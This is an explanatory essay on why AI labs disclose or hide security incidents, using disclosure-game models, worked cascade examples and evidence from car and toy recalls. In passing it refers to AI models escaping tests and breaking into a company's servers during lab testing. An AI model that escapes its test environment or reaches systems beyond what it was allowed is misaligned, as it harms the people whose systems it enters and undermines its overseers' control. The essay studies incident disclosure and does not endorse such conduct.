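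They estimate an average disclosure cost of 1.77 standard deviations of earnings, which is large, but costs vary widely, with a standard deviation of 4.04. Under the model, about a third of companies therefore have a negative cost, which means they gain from disclosing whatever the news is. Some AI labs could be in this position. Morningstar describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand, and a company that sells itself on safety may benefit from candour even when the incident is embarrassing.

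The estimate shows that costs differ widely, but the exact figure is less reliable. The calculation assumes that a company's cost is unrelated to its earnings, and when the researchers dropped that assumption, the data no longer determined a single answer. "Cost" here also covers anything other than the news itself that affects the decision to disclose, including a policy of never issuing forecasts. A disappointing forecast also rarely gives an outsider grounds to sue, whereas a break-in might.

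### Suits for speaking and suits for staying silent

Staying silent can also carry legal risk. GlaxoSmithKline, a drug company, agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion after withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the government about two internal studies that the company had concealed. The drug's sales and the company's share price had already fallen in 2007, when outside researchers published similar findings, so concealing the studies had only delayed the bad news and added a penalty.

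Marinovic and Varas modeled this case. In their model, only a firm's manager knows whether the firm is sound. Proving that it is sound costs money, while admitting that it is unsound is free. If it is unsound, outsiders may discover this at any time, and the firm then pays a penalty for having hidden it.

Suppose a lab gains 1 a year if everyone is certain that it is sound, and proportionately less if they have doubts. If outsiders uncover hidden incidents at a rate of 0.2 a year and the penalty is 3, the expected penalty for hiding one is 0.6 a year. A lab with an incident therefore stays silent as long as the audience thinks it more than 60% likely to be sound. The longer a lab is silent, the more time there has been for something to go wrong, so the audience's confidence gradually declines. Once it reaches 60%, the lab has nothing more to gain by hiding the incident.

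Even then, an unsound lab does not always disclose. If the audience were sure that an unsound lab would disclose at that point, it would take continued silence as proof that the lab was sound. Its confidence would jump to 100%, and an unsound lab would then want to stay silent. In equilibrium, an unsound lab discloses with a probability just high enough to stop the audience's confidence from falling further. It would always disclose at once only if hiding cost at least 1 a year, for example because the penalty was 5.

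The risk of a penalty also makes the audience think better of a silent firm, since an unsound one might have disclosed its problems by now. A sound firm then has less reason to pay for proof, and stops providing any when proof is expensive enough. This is the opposite of the unraveling argument, and it gives the paper its title, *No news is good news*. Marinovic and Varas find that a firm can be better off with a high risk of litigation than with none, because its silence becomes believable and it saves the cost of proof. For a lab with no incidents, relying on silence could be cheaper than an audited search of its logs.

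This depends heavily on discovery. An incident in an internal test may have no victim to notice it, and if outsiders found such incidents at a rate of only 0.02 a year, the same penalty of 3 would give a lab an expected penalty of just 0.06 for hiding one. The lab could then keep quiet until almost nobody trusted it. Larger penalties cannot eliminate concealment if discovery depends on people who investigate for a reward. In a version of the model with such a whistle-blower, some concealment always remains, because nobody would have a reason to investigate if firms never hid anything.

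The assumption that admitting bad news costs nothing is also doubtful for an AI lab, because the admission may itself start a lawsuit. Marinovic and Varas say that similar results hold if admitting bad news costs something, provided it costs less than proving good news. They compare the problem to inspecting a space shuttle, where one defective part shows that the shuttle doesn't work, but showing that it works means checking every part. The comparison seems to fit a lab's logs, though a large enough lawsuit could still make admitting bad news cost more than proving good news.

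Researchers disagree about whether corporate disclosure prevents lawsuits or provokes them. Douglas Skinner argued in 1994 that an early warning weakens the claim that managers hid something and shortens the time in which investors buy at an inflated price. That same year, Jennifer Francis, Donna Philbrick and Katherine Schipper published evidence suggesting that disclosure triggers suits. In the whistle-blower version of the model, investigations and disclosures tend to occur together because both start when confidence in a firm is low, not because one causes the other.

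A lab that has harmed someone outside the lab faces both risks, since the victim can also object to learning of the harm too late to limit it. If the lab has sold shares to the public, investors might also sue it for hiding bad news. The balance between these risks also affects how labs influence each other. Kartik, Lee and Suen find in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that, under some conditions, one party's disclosure encourages others to disclose when concealment is costly and discourages them when disclosure is costly.

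## How one lab's disclosure changes the next lab's choice

After one lab discloses an incident, customers may suspect its silent rivals of hiding something similar. They may also start to take such incidents more seriously, and journalists may look for more of them. The rivals can also see how the public and the authorities treat the first lab. Some of these changes make the next lab more likely to disclose, and others make it less likely.

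### Suspicion of similar firms

After Citibank announced how many of its Third World loans were in default, many other large banks did the same. Other waste companies took write-offs after Chambers Development did, and insurers disclosed, one after another, what they might owe for hurricanes Hugo and Andrew. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) proposes an explanation that requires only that managers care about their share price.

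In one model of voluntary disclosure, a firm may or may not have received private news, and it can disclose in either of two periods. Firms tend to receive news at the same time, but the content of one firm's news has no bearing on another's. If many firms disclose in the first period, investors infer that the silent ones have probably received news too and are hiding it because it is bad. Staying silent becomes less attractive, so more firms disclose in the second period. *Multi-firm voluntary disclosures for correlated operations* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2014) points out that the model omits any effect of one firm's news on the outlook for its industry. In the model, a firm that discloses good news therefore prompts others to disclose as readily as one that discloses bad news.

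AI labs could be exposed in this way through a common cause, meaning a shared flaw, supplier or event that gives several labs incidents at once. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the labs share a flaw, such as a fault in test software that they all use. A lab has an incident with a chance of 0.9 if the flaw exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. Before anyone discloses, the audience's belief that a given lab has had an incident is

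0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

With labs valued from 0 to 1 as before, that belief gives a disclosure threshold of 0.82.

Of the 0.34 probability that a lab has had an incident, 0.27 comes from cases where the flaw exists. When one lab discloses, the audience therefore raises its estimate of the probability of the flaw to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79. The probability that another lab has had an incident rises to 0.74, before the audience allows for that lab's silence. A second disclosure raises the probability of the flaw to 0.97 and the probability of an incident at each remaining lab to 0.88. The disclosure threshold falls to 0.56 after one disclosure and 0.41 after two. Labs would disclose 18% of incidents when no other lab has disclosed, 44% after one disclosure and 59% after two.

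In a hypothetical group of four labs, incidents have left the labs worth 0.90, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.30. At first only the lab worth 0.90 discloses. That lowers the threshold for disclosing to 0.56, so the lab worth 0.65 discloses, which lowers the threshold to 0.41, so the lab worth 0.45 discloses too. This is a cascade, in which each disclosure makes the next one more likely. The lab worth 0.30 never discloses. Even if the flaw were certain, one lab in ten would have avoided an incident, so the belief that a given lab had one cannot rise above 0.9, and the threshold cannot fall below 0.37.

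The audience should also account for the remaining labs' silence, which is slight evidence against a flaw. Doing so raises the two later thresholds to about 0.60 and 0.42, but the same three labs still disclose in the same order.

The strength of the common cause matters much more. If the chance of an incident were 0.5 for a lab with the flaw and 0.27 for a lab without it, the audience would start from the same 0.34 belief that a lab had an incident. But one disclosure would raise that belief to only 0.37 and lower the threshold from 0.82 to only 0.81. A break-in at one lab should therefore raise much more suspicion about labs that use the same contractor or test design than about labs that are merely in the same industry.

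### Bad news about the whole industry

A rival's disclosure can also make the audience think worse of every lab, for example by showing that a model that escapes a test can do real damage. This may not make a lab with a milder incident more likely to disclose, even though its news would compare well with what people now expected. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer found this possibility in a model of one firm and a piece of public news.

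A made-up example shows why. Suppose firms are worth between 30 and 70 in ordinary conditions and between 10 and 50 in bad ones, with every value equally likely, and only half the managers know what their own firm is worth. If everyone learns the conditions first, Dye's model predicts that informed managers will disclose when their firm is worth more than 46.6 in ordinary conditions or 26.6 in bad ones. The manager of a firm worth 40 would therefore disclose only in bad conditions. But fewer firms are worth as much as 40 in bad conditions. The two effects cancel exactly, and 59% of informed managers disclose in either case. Acharya and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the news arrives before a firm could have disclosed, as long as the news is unrelated to whether the manager is informed.

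Acharya and colleagues' result doesn't rule out the cascade, because in their model the news changes only what a report would probably contain. In the cascade, a rival's disclosure makes it more likely that a silent lab has something to report.

This result changes if managers can disclose before the industry news arrives. Disclosure is irreversible, so a manager who discloses early gives up the chance that good industry news will lift the price of silent firms even higher. Managers with very good news of their own disclose early anyway, while those with middling news wait.

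Suppose that in the same example conditions may also turn out to be good, with firms worth between 50 and 90, and that every informed manager of a firm worth more than 55 discloses before news about conditions arrives. If the news is bad, no firm is worth more than 50, so no manager has disclosed yet, and 59% of informed managers disclose as soon as it arrives. If conditions are ordinary, the 21% of informed managers whose firms are worth between 46.6 and 55 disclose at that point. If conditions are good, most informed managers have already disclosed, and the rest prefer to be taken for average, so nobody discloses after the news. Disclosures therefore cluster after bad news but not after good news, whereas in Dye and Sridharan's model they cluster after both.

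Acharya and colleagues also find that if everyone knows when the news will arrive, firms stop disclosing just before it. Disclosing then would raise a firm's share price for only a few days, and the firm would lose the chance to benefit if the news turned out to be good. This blackout disappears when the date is unpredictable. A lab might reasonably hold back an incident report in the week before a government review of the industry, but it could not do the same before a break-in at a rival, because it would not know when to expect one.

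In this model the news comes from outside or from a firm that had to release it, but a rival lab can usually choose whether to disclose. Acharya and colleagues expected bad news to produce clusters of disclosures when firms have that choice too, but left this as a conjecture because the calculations were too difficult. Back, Carlin and colleagues, in *American Disclosure Options*, later modeled several related firms that choose when to disclose to risk-averse investors. Firms again wait in the hope that a peer's good news will raise their own share price, and a disclosure that is only moderately good can prompt others to disclose because it is less good than people had hoped.

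When related firms must decide at the same time whether to disclose, they may disclose less than they would alone. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski find a bandwagon effect that raises every firm's threshold for disclosing, because a silent firm may benefit from good news that another firm releases. A second effect lowers the threshold for firms whose information is less precise than average, so some firms disclose more than they would alone.

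The exact cancellation also requires an audience that reasons perfectly. In an experiment reported in *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026), receivers saw a public signal related to the sender's secret information. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers guessed higher when a sender stayed silent. With such an audience, bad news about the industry could prompt disclosures even from labs that had no earlier chance to make them. Good news could have the opposite effect, which economists call crowding out. If an outside study reported that AI tests were generally secure, a lab with a break-in to report would be more comfortable staying silent. Chen and Jin found that the signal could leave receivers less informed than they would have been without it, especially if it was related to the sender's information closely enough to sway them but too loosely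 to replace a disclosure.

### A greater risk of discovery

When one lab admits an incident, journalists, researchers and possible victims learn what to look for at other labs. In the earlier example based on Marinovic and Varas' model, outsiders uncovered hidden incidents at a rate of 0.2 a year, which made the expected penalty 0.6 a year. If a rival's disclosure raised the rate to 0.35, the expected penalty would be 1.05 a year. That is more than the 1 a year a lab could gain from a perfect reputation, so the lab would disclose at once. But if outsiders can't see a lab's internal test logs, more interest from journalists may hardly change the rate.

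The risk of discovery can also change how a lab responds to what other labs reveal. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study several parties that may each have separate evidence about the same question, such as whether a widely used test method is safe. A party that has evidence can reveal it or hide it. Hiding it may harm that party, either through psychological discomfort or because an auditor or whistle-blower may expose it later. Their example is the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

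Suppose first that neither disclosing nor hiding evidence has any direct downside. Each party then discloses exactly as much as it would if it were the only one. This is consistent with the cancellation in Acharya and colleagues' model, and it depends on a similar assumption, that one party having evidence doesn't make another more likely to have some.

Suppose a lab risks a penalty for hiding its evidence. If it is only just willing to take that risk, it must benefit from hiding because the audience thinks better of it than the evidence would justify. The lab expects other labs' disclosures to move the audience's belief closer to what the lab believes is true. It would then lose part of its undeserved reputation and still risk the penalty, so hiding becomes less attractive.

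If disclosing is costly, other labs' disclosures instead give a lab less reason to disclose. A lab that is only just willing to stay silent accepts that its audience thinks worse of it than it deserves, because disclosing would be costly. It expects the other labs' disclosures to correct the audience's view without its having to disclose. Kartik and colleagues say that which case applies depends on the net cost of disclosing. A rival's disclosure may therefore discourage disclosure by a lab that mainly fears lawsuits over what it admits, but encourage it by a lab that mainly fears being caught.

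In *Random Disclosure Costs*, a penalty for silence can count as a negative disclosure cost, so it is easy to add to the cascade. After one disclosure the threshold was 0.56, but it would fall to 0.47 if the second lab also expected a penalty of 0.10 for hiding its incident.

### Less blame for the second lab

The first lab to admit a particular kind of failure looks careless, but by the time a third lab admits it, the failure may look like a problem with the technology. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, made a similar argument about banks whose managers have short horizons. As Acharya and colleagues describe the model, a bank may hide its bad loans when the economy is good by lending the borrowers more. When the economy is bad, banks reveal their losses, because good and bad managers then produce the same results and a loss no longer shows that a manager is bad.

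Being blamed less affects a lab's choice much as a lower disclosure cost would. Suppose the first lab to disclose expects a cost of 0.20 and the second expects 0.05. With the audience's initial belief at 0.34, no lab will disclose first at a cost above about 0.17, so both stay silent. But if an outsider exposes the first lab's incident, the second lab's threshold is 0.61, so it would disclose voluntarily if it were worth 0.65. An outsider can therefore start a cascade of disclosures that no lab would have started. Hugging Face was in a position to do this when it announced its break-in five days before OpenAI's disclosure (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

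A lab's decision to disclose can depend as much on what it expects other labs to do as on the facts, as in the two-lab game where silence and disclosure were both equilibria. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) reaches a similar result for people deciding whether to speak openly, even if everyone has all the relevant facts. Two industries with the same incidents and laws could behave quite differently because only labs in one of them expect others to disclose too.

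A lab that discloses after another can avoid only some of the blame. If its incident is much worse than the first lab's, it cannot easily present the two as similar. If it found the incident months before disclosing it, people will also ask why it waited.

### Rivals that wait, exploit or distrust

A lab with an undisclosed incident may prefer to wait and see what happens to another lab that discloses first. *Strategic Timing of IPOs and Disclosure* (Aghamolla and Guttman, 2021) models companies that delay going public for the same reason, to see how investors receive their peers' offerings. If every lab waits, none can learn from another's disclosure.

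Greater transparency between labs doesn't necessarily make them disclose sooner. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a model of firms in an AI race that would all benefit if everyone stopped. When a firm can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation before it stops too. If firms trust each other moderately, better detection can therefore at first eliminate the equilibrium in which they stop early. Stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough. The model is about halting development, so it applies to incidents only by analogy, but labs that could easily monitor each other's disclosures might wait longer to make their own.

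Rivals can also exploit an admission. If customers leave the first lab for one that seems to have a clean record, the second lab could lose that business by disclosing. Suppose looking cleaner than its rival is worth 0.10 to the second lab. It would lose that 0.10 by disclosing, so its threshold after the first disclosure is 0.67 instead of 0.56. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence and considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that many people expect to bring about cooperation. In the model, a warning shot has little effect unless it leads to liability or otherwise changes what the developers stand to gain. If each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a warning shot makes the race faster. A lab that thinks this way might respond to another lab's incident report by hurrying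 to replace that lab.

A rival may not believe a lab's report. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented in 2026, describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning has to consider that the sender may have exaggerated the danger to slow it down. If labs can choose which evidence to share, they can make a warning look more serious, which undermines trust in all shared evidence. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

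The model also has what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its existing state after conditions change. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action.

The distrust in this model is about whether the sender is exaggerating the danger. A victim's records can confirm that an AI model got into a company's servers, but not whether the same thing would happen with another lab's model, which is what a rival has reason to doubt. A report with enough technical detail for other labs to repeat the test would be more persuasive, but it would also reveal more.

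### When a cascade stalls

A cascade stalls when it ends while some labs still have undisclosed incidents. This can happen when the treatment of the first lab frightens the others. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). In the same article, Laseter, of the University of Virginia's Darden business school, warned that rules could unintentionally discourage voluntary reports and leave both government and industry less informed. A lab that expected its own report to bring more such bills would have another reason not to disclose.

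*Random Disclosure Costs* gives an equation that combines a fixed disclosure cost with doubt about whether a firm has anything to report. Adapting it to labs that are worth 1 if they have had no incident gives

threshold = c + [√(1 − p²(1 − c²)) − (1 − p)] / p

where p is the belief that a lab has had an incident and c is the cost it expects. The part after the plus sign is the value of silence. If c is zero, this is the same formula as before.

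Suppose the first lab disclosed expecting no cost, but the other labs see the public reaction and learn to expect a cost of 0.20. The belief still rises to 0.74, but the threshold for disclosing is 0.78 instead of 0.56. Labs worth more than 0.82 after their incidents would have disclosed already, so the first disclosure prompts only those worth between 0.78 and 0.82 to disclose. That is 4% of incidents, compared with 26% if there were no cost.

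| Labs that have disclosed | Belief that another lab has had an incident | Threshold with no cost | Threshold with a cost of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.82 | No lab discloses |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

In the four-lab example, the lab worth 0.65 now stays silent, and so do the two below it. It would have disclosed if one other lab had disclosed first, because the threshold would then have been 0.64. But no lab lies between 0.78 and 0.82 to do that, so three of the four incidents stay hidden.

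In general, one disclosure prompts another only if the value of silence falls by more than the expected cost rises and some lab lies between the old threshold and the new one. A cascade needs both conditions to hold at every step. In the stall, the value of silence fell by 0.24, from 0.82 to 0.58, which was only slightly more than the 0.20 rise in cost.

Cascades also become easier to stop as they continue, because the audience learns less from each new disclosure. If the earlier labs all expected no cost when they disclosed, the first disclosure can prompt another lab to disclose if the new expected cost is below 0.23. That limit falls to 0.14 after the second disclosure and 0.03 after the third. With the weaker shared flaw, a cost of about 0.02 would stop the cascade after the first disclosure. A lawsuit against the third lab to disclose could therefore deter the remaining labs more than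 the same lawsuit against the first.

These calculations assume that labs react to each disclosure as it comes and don't plan ahead. A lab that foresaw the whole cascade might disclose early to get credit for candour, or hold out in the hope that another lab's punishment would stop the cascade. The calculations also assume that all labs expect the same harm from disclosing. In practice, a lab with a strong legal position or a brand built on safety might disclose at 0.65 when others would not, and one such lab can restart a cascade.

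### Pressure or common cause

Labs that disclose within weeks of each other may be reacting to one another. They may also have had incidents at the same time for the same reason, in which case they might have disclosed anyway.

The cascade example contains both effects. Before anyone discloses, the chance that a given lab has had an incident and would report it is 18% of 34%, or about 6%. If a rival discloses but the audience pays no attention, the threshold stays at 0.82. The chance that the second lab discloses still rises to 13%, because the rival's incident is a sign of a shared flaw. If the threshold falls to 0.56, the chance rises to 32%. Pressure accounts only for this last increase, since the chance would have more than doubled even if the labs had no influence on each other.

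Many studies of herding find patterns that a common cause could also produce. *Herd behavior in voluntary disclosure decisions*, for example, finds that a company is more likely to forecast its capital spending when more of its industry has already done so.

The most direct evidence of pressure would be each lab's internal record of when it found an incident, compared with when it published. A lab that found an incident in April and published it a week after a rival's July report was probably responding to pressure. If the lab found the incident in July and published promptly, it may have done so only because of the discovery. A lab that searches its logs only because it learned from a rival's report where to look, as Anthropic did, is harder to classify. The rival's report certainly caused that disclosure, but it may have done so by supplying information rather than by making silence riskier.

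Looking at which labs follow also helps to distinguish pressure from a common cause. Pressure comes through the audience, so it should be strongest between labs with the same customers or investors, while a common cause affects labs with the same software, contractors or test methods. *Investor Overlap and Diffusion of Disclosure Practices* applied this idea to companies that reported more about their market risks than regulators required. Companies were more likely to follow a first mover if the two shared institutional investors, particularly investors with influence over managers' disclosure decisions. *Organizational Herding in Advertising Spending Disclosures* compared companies whose peer groups only partly overlapped, which helps to separate a peer's influence from conditions that affect a whole group. Either method would be difficult to repeat convincingly with only a handful of leading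 AI labs, most of which compete for the same customers.

The severity of the incidents can also help distinguish pressure from a common cause. If each disclosure adds pressure, the remaining labs become willing to report worse incidents, including ones they had previously decided to hide, so severity should rise from earlier disclosures to later ones. A common cause alone gives no reason to expect that order. But serious incidents can also take longer to investigate, so the order is stronger evidence of pressure when the labs had finished investigating before the first disclosure.

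The reaction to the first disclosure may also help show whether other labs disclose in response to it or only because a shared flaw caused incidents at several labs. If a court or regulator punishes the first lab harshly and voluntary disclosures then become rare, the labs were probably paying attention to each other, since the punishment cannot have changed how many incidents the shared flaw had already caused. Confidential sharing between labs could provide an even better test. Suppose a lab privately tells its rivals about a flaw, and they find incidents of their own but publish nothing until the first lab's incident becomes public. Their technical information would have been the same throughout, so their decision to publish would have to come from what people outside the labs had learned.

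## What product recalls show

Carmakers have had to decide thousands of times whether to admit a defect, often while rivals faced the same decision. Recalls are therefore much more likely than a handful of AI incidents to show whether one company's disclosure pressures others to disclose or the timing is coincidental.

### Clusters of car recalls

On 21 August 2017, Ford announced a recall over leaky fuel tank valves. Within days, Honda recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler recalled oil hoses. In *Hiding in the Herd* (2022), Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues used 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013 to test whether recalls regularly cluster like this.

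They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model of events that set off further events, which seismologists apply to earthquakes and aftershocks. In simplified form, the rate at which a carmaker issues recalls on a given day is

rate = b + Σ θe^(−ωd)

Here b is the background rate, which depends on the carmaker, the quarter of the year, and the age and sales of the car model. The sum runs over rivals' recent recalls. Each one initially raises the rate by θ, and the effect fades at speed ω over d, the number of days since that recall. If the background rate on some day is 2 and rivals' recalls add 3, a recall on that day has a 60% chance of being a response to rivals. The researchers used these probabilities to decide which recalls started a cluster and which followed.

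Most of the recalls (73%) fell into 266 clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The company that opened a cluster suffered a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than the penalties of those that followed. Its penalty was also larger if more time had passed since the last cluster. Followers benefited less the longer they waited after the first recall, so a carmaker with a defect did best by announcing its recall soon after another company had opened a cluster.

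Suppose the first company to announce a recall loses $10 million and the next loses $6 million. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival will announce one tomorrow, waiting a day saves it $400,000 on average. It will wait as long as the defect costs it less than that per day, for example in compensation to injured drivers. Once a rival announces a recall, the company has no reason to wait. The first recall then prompts others, partly because those companies were waiting for someone else to go first. In this account, a rival's announcement changes when a company discloses, but not necessarily whether it does.

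But companies gained little by waiting. From the day before the announcement to five days after it, shares fell by an average of 0.89% more than expected for a leading recall and 0.22% more for a following one. Leading recalls tended to be larger, which explains part of that gap. Within about a month, neither drop was detectable. It seems unlikely that many managers knowingly left dangerous cars on the road for so little, and Ball, one of the researchers, said in ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* (2021) that the delays could be unconscious.

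Investors are also only part of a company's audience. *Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) examined recalls from 2010 to 2015 and found that delaying relative to competitors helped a company, with diminishing returns, but that the company that went first had an advantage in sales. Customers may have given it some credit for candour that investors did not.

### Chance, suppliers and regulators

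The 73% figure is much less striking than it sounds, because random events bunch together too. The sample averages one recall every 5.6 days. If recalls had come at random at that steady rate, there would still have been about 180 gaps of 16 days or more, each ending with a recall that looked like the start of a cluster. About six more recalls would have followed each one within 34 days, compared with 7.6 in the study.

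A better test is whether one recall makes another more likely after accounting for the quarter, the company and the car model. In the study, a recall on any of the previous 15 days raised the chance of another by 2% to 8% of its usual level, depending on the day. Earlier recalls had no clear effect. So chance probably doesn't explain everything, but any single recall had only a modest influence.

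Shared suppliers can also cause clusters. Automotive Fleet (2014) cited the recalls of Takata's airbag inflators as an example of one supplier affecting several carmakers. But companies with the same faulty part would usually recall the same component, and only 81 of the 266 clusters included a later recall for the same component as the first. This is evidence against a shared cause, although coincidental clusters would also be expected to involve unrelated defects.

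Regulators may press several companies at once. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, influenced about a quarter of recalls from 2004 to 2013, according to its *2024 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2025). The number it influenced more than doubled from 137 in 2007 to 288 in 2008, so the agency was busier in some periods than in others. The study controls for the calendar quarter, which should remove the effect of a long campaign but could miss one that lasted a few weeks.

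About 31% of Toyota's recalls opened a cluster, compared with 5% to 9% for other companies. Ball concludes that companies like to hide their recalls behind those of a rival with an excellent reputation. Another possible explanation is that Toyota paid less attention to its rivals, since a company that recalls cars whenever it finds a defect will more often be the first to announce one after a period without recalls.

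As with AI labs, the clearest evidence would be the date on which each company learned of its defect. Carmakers did not have to give NHTSA that date, as Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, reports, whereas the Food and Drug Administration required it for recalls of drugs and medical devices. The researchers recommend that NHTSA collect the date and publish it in a searchable form. The agency responded that it already reviews recall reports for timeliness, according to MotorBiscuit's *Why Are Recall Announcements Being Delayed by Automakers?*

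Car recalls have since become so common that the pattern could hardly appear in the same form. Ford alone had 153 in 2025, according to CBS News' *Ford leads automakers with record 153 recalls in 2025, study finds*, or one every two or three days, so the industry no longer has 16-day gaps. A carmaker can now nearly always announce a recall soon after others, when it will draw less attention. AI labs' incident reports are still rare enough for the first one to stand out.

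### What a recall does to rivals

A recall can lower or raise rivals' sales. In 2007 American regulators issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the toys had too much lead, usually in the paint, and almost all came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) compares monthly sales of toys for infants and preschool children from 2005 to 2007. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing sold about 25% less at Christmas 2007 than at Christmas 2005. The economy is unlikely to be the main reason, since book sales were flat and video game sales rose by 43% in 2007.

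Manufacturers with recalls sold about 30% less of the types of toy involved, but their other toys did no worse than other manufacturers' toys. Shoppers seem to have blamed the type of toy and how it was made more than the particular company, though they may not have known which company made which toy. In the published version of the study, which counts 212 recalls in 2007, Freedman and colleagues again find large losses for manufacturers that had no recalls.

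Rivals fared much better after Volkswagen recalled its New Sagitar model in China in October 2014. In *How Do Brands Change Their Advertising Spending*, Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024) followed 62 competing models for 31 weeks across 308 parts of the country. The recall raised the competitors' sales by an average of 35.3%.

After the recall, competitors cut spending on advertisements about quality by 71% and increased spending on advertisements about price by 25%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to managers' fear of unflattering comparisons with the recalled car. They also mention a bolder response from 2010, when Toyota recalled cars with sticking accelerator pedals. General Motors offered incentives to Toyota owners who switched, even though some of the GM brands it advertised used the same pedal.

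The Volkswagen case resembles the earlier example of a lab that has more to lose by disclosing because it gains from looking cleaner than its rival. If the public blames a common practice, as it did with the toys, a company with an undisclosed problem loses customers even if it stays silent, so it has less to lose by disclosing. Recalls may also lead rivals to develop new products faster. *Product Recalls and New Product Development* finds that some types of company, including publicly traded ones, sped up new products by more than two weeks when competitors' recalls rose by one standard deviation.

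### Whether companies learn more from recalls they start themselves

One argument for leaving disclosure to companies is that they learn more from a problem they have chosen to confront. Haunschild and Rhee (2004) tested this in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, using all recalls by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Voluntary recalls reduced a company's later involuntary recalls more than mandated ones did. They attribute this at least partly to shallower learning after a mandated recall, which a company may treat as something to get through. The effect differed between carmakers with a broad range of models and those with a narrow one.

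But companies and regulators tend to start different kinds of recall. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?*, examined the six largest carmakers from 1980 to 1998 and found that the government tended to initiate larger, less hazardous recalls involving older models and financially weak companies. Manufacturers were more likely to initiate inexpensive ones. A financially weak company could have more trouble later because it has less money for engineering, regardless of who started its last recall. The number of involuntary recalls is also an imperfect measure of learning. A carmaker could have fewer of them because its cars have become safer or because it has learned to act before the regulator does.

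The finding still gives some reason to worry about a system in which labs report only what officials have already found. It is weaker evidence against a general duty to report, because carmakers had such a duty when they made most of the recalls that Haunschild and Rhee call voluntary.

### The law behind a "voluntary" recall

Under a 1966 law, American manufacturers must remedy known safety defects, and NHTSA can order a recall if they do not. A manufacturer files a recall report once it determines that a defect exists, and must notify owners of a remedy within 60 days of filing. Much of its freedom to delay comes earlier, while it is deciding whether a problem counts as a safety defect.

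Car companies start most recalls themselves. *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, an industry guide from the law firm Honigman, describes the vast majority of recent recalls as having little or no involvement from NHTSA. But a carmaker that starts a recall is meeting a legal duty before anyone enforces it, while no law required Anthropic's July disclosure.

The regulator can also find defects without waiting for the company to disclose them. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) describes how drivers send complaints to NHTSA, which publishes them, and how manufacturers must file quarterly reports of deaths, injuries and property damage. The agency opened 628 defect investigations between January 2009 and May 2021. But it has too few staff to pursue every lead, and investigating too early can waste resources or push a company into a premature recall.

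Companies that hide defects or delay recalls can face large penalties. Honda, for example, was fined $70 million, and the broadcaster Audacy reports that NHTSA also fined Ford for delays in recalling faulty cameras. General Motors paid $900 million to settle a criminal charge over an ignition switch defect linked to 124 deaths. The government found that the company had known of the defect as early as 2004. NHTSA considered a formal investigation in 2007 and again in 2010 but decided against it both times. A legal duty to report defects can therefore fail for years if the regulator doesn't follow up on warning signs.

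Carmakers now seem more likely to start a recall without pressure from the regulator. NHTSA influenced 44 of 1,073 recalls in 2024, or 4%, compared with about 25% in the decade to 2013. The total number of recalls rose over the same period. This could mean that the threat of penalties works, or that the agency applies less pressure. The recalls it influenced in 2024 covered 21% of all the vehicles and equipment involved, so companies may need more pressure when a recall is large.

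### How well the comparison fits AI

Chris Parker of the Darden business school drew the comparison with recalls in a July 2026 article published by the school, soon after OpenAI's disclosure. He argued that companies sometimes find defects that customers and regulators cannot observe, so they need incentives to disclose and correct them, and credible consequences if they do not. This part of the comparison is sound, because a lab's test logs are at least as hidden from outsiders as a carmaker's engineering files.

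Defects in cars and AI systems are less alike. Darden notes that a company can usually identify a faulty car part and replace it, whereas an AI system's behaviour may depend on its instructions, its environment and the other technologies it works with. A carmaker can announce a recall and a repair together, and for nearly 80% of vehicle recalls from 2020 to 2024 the final remedy was available within 60 days. A lab may be unable to show that it has removed a behaviour, or even to say exactly which models have it. In that case, its disclosure worries customers more than a recall would and does less to resolve the problem.

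The contrast is weaker for newer cars. Manufacturers repaired about 6.8 million recalled vehicles in 2024 with over-the-air software updates, and Cruise, Pony.ai and Waymo have all recalled driverless systems. A recall can therefore deal with faulty behaviour as well as a faulty part. Some AI incidents also have causes that are easy to isolate, such as the live internet connection on the machines in Anthropic's tests.

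But software also makes it easier to correct a fault without telling anyone. A carmaker can't replace a million airbags unless owners bring in their cars, but a lab can change a model on its own servers overnight without anyone outside learning why. The repair may therefore create no pressure on the lab to disclose. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) describe how software has already made it less clear what manufacturers must do about recalls.

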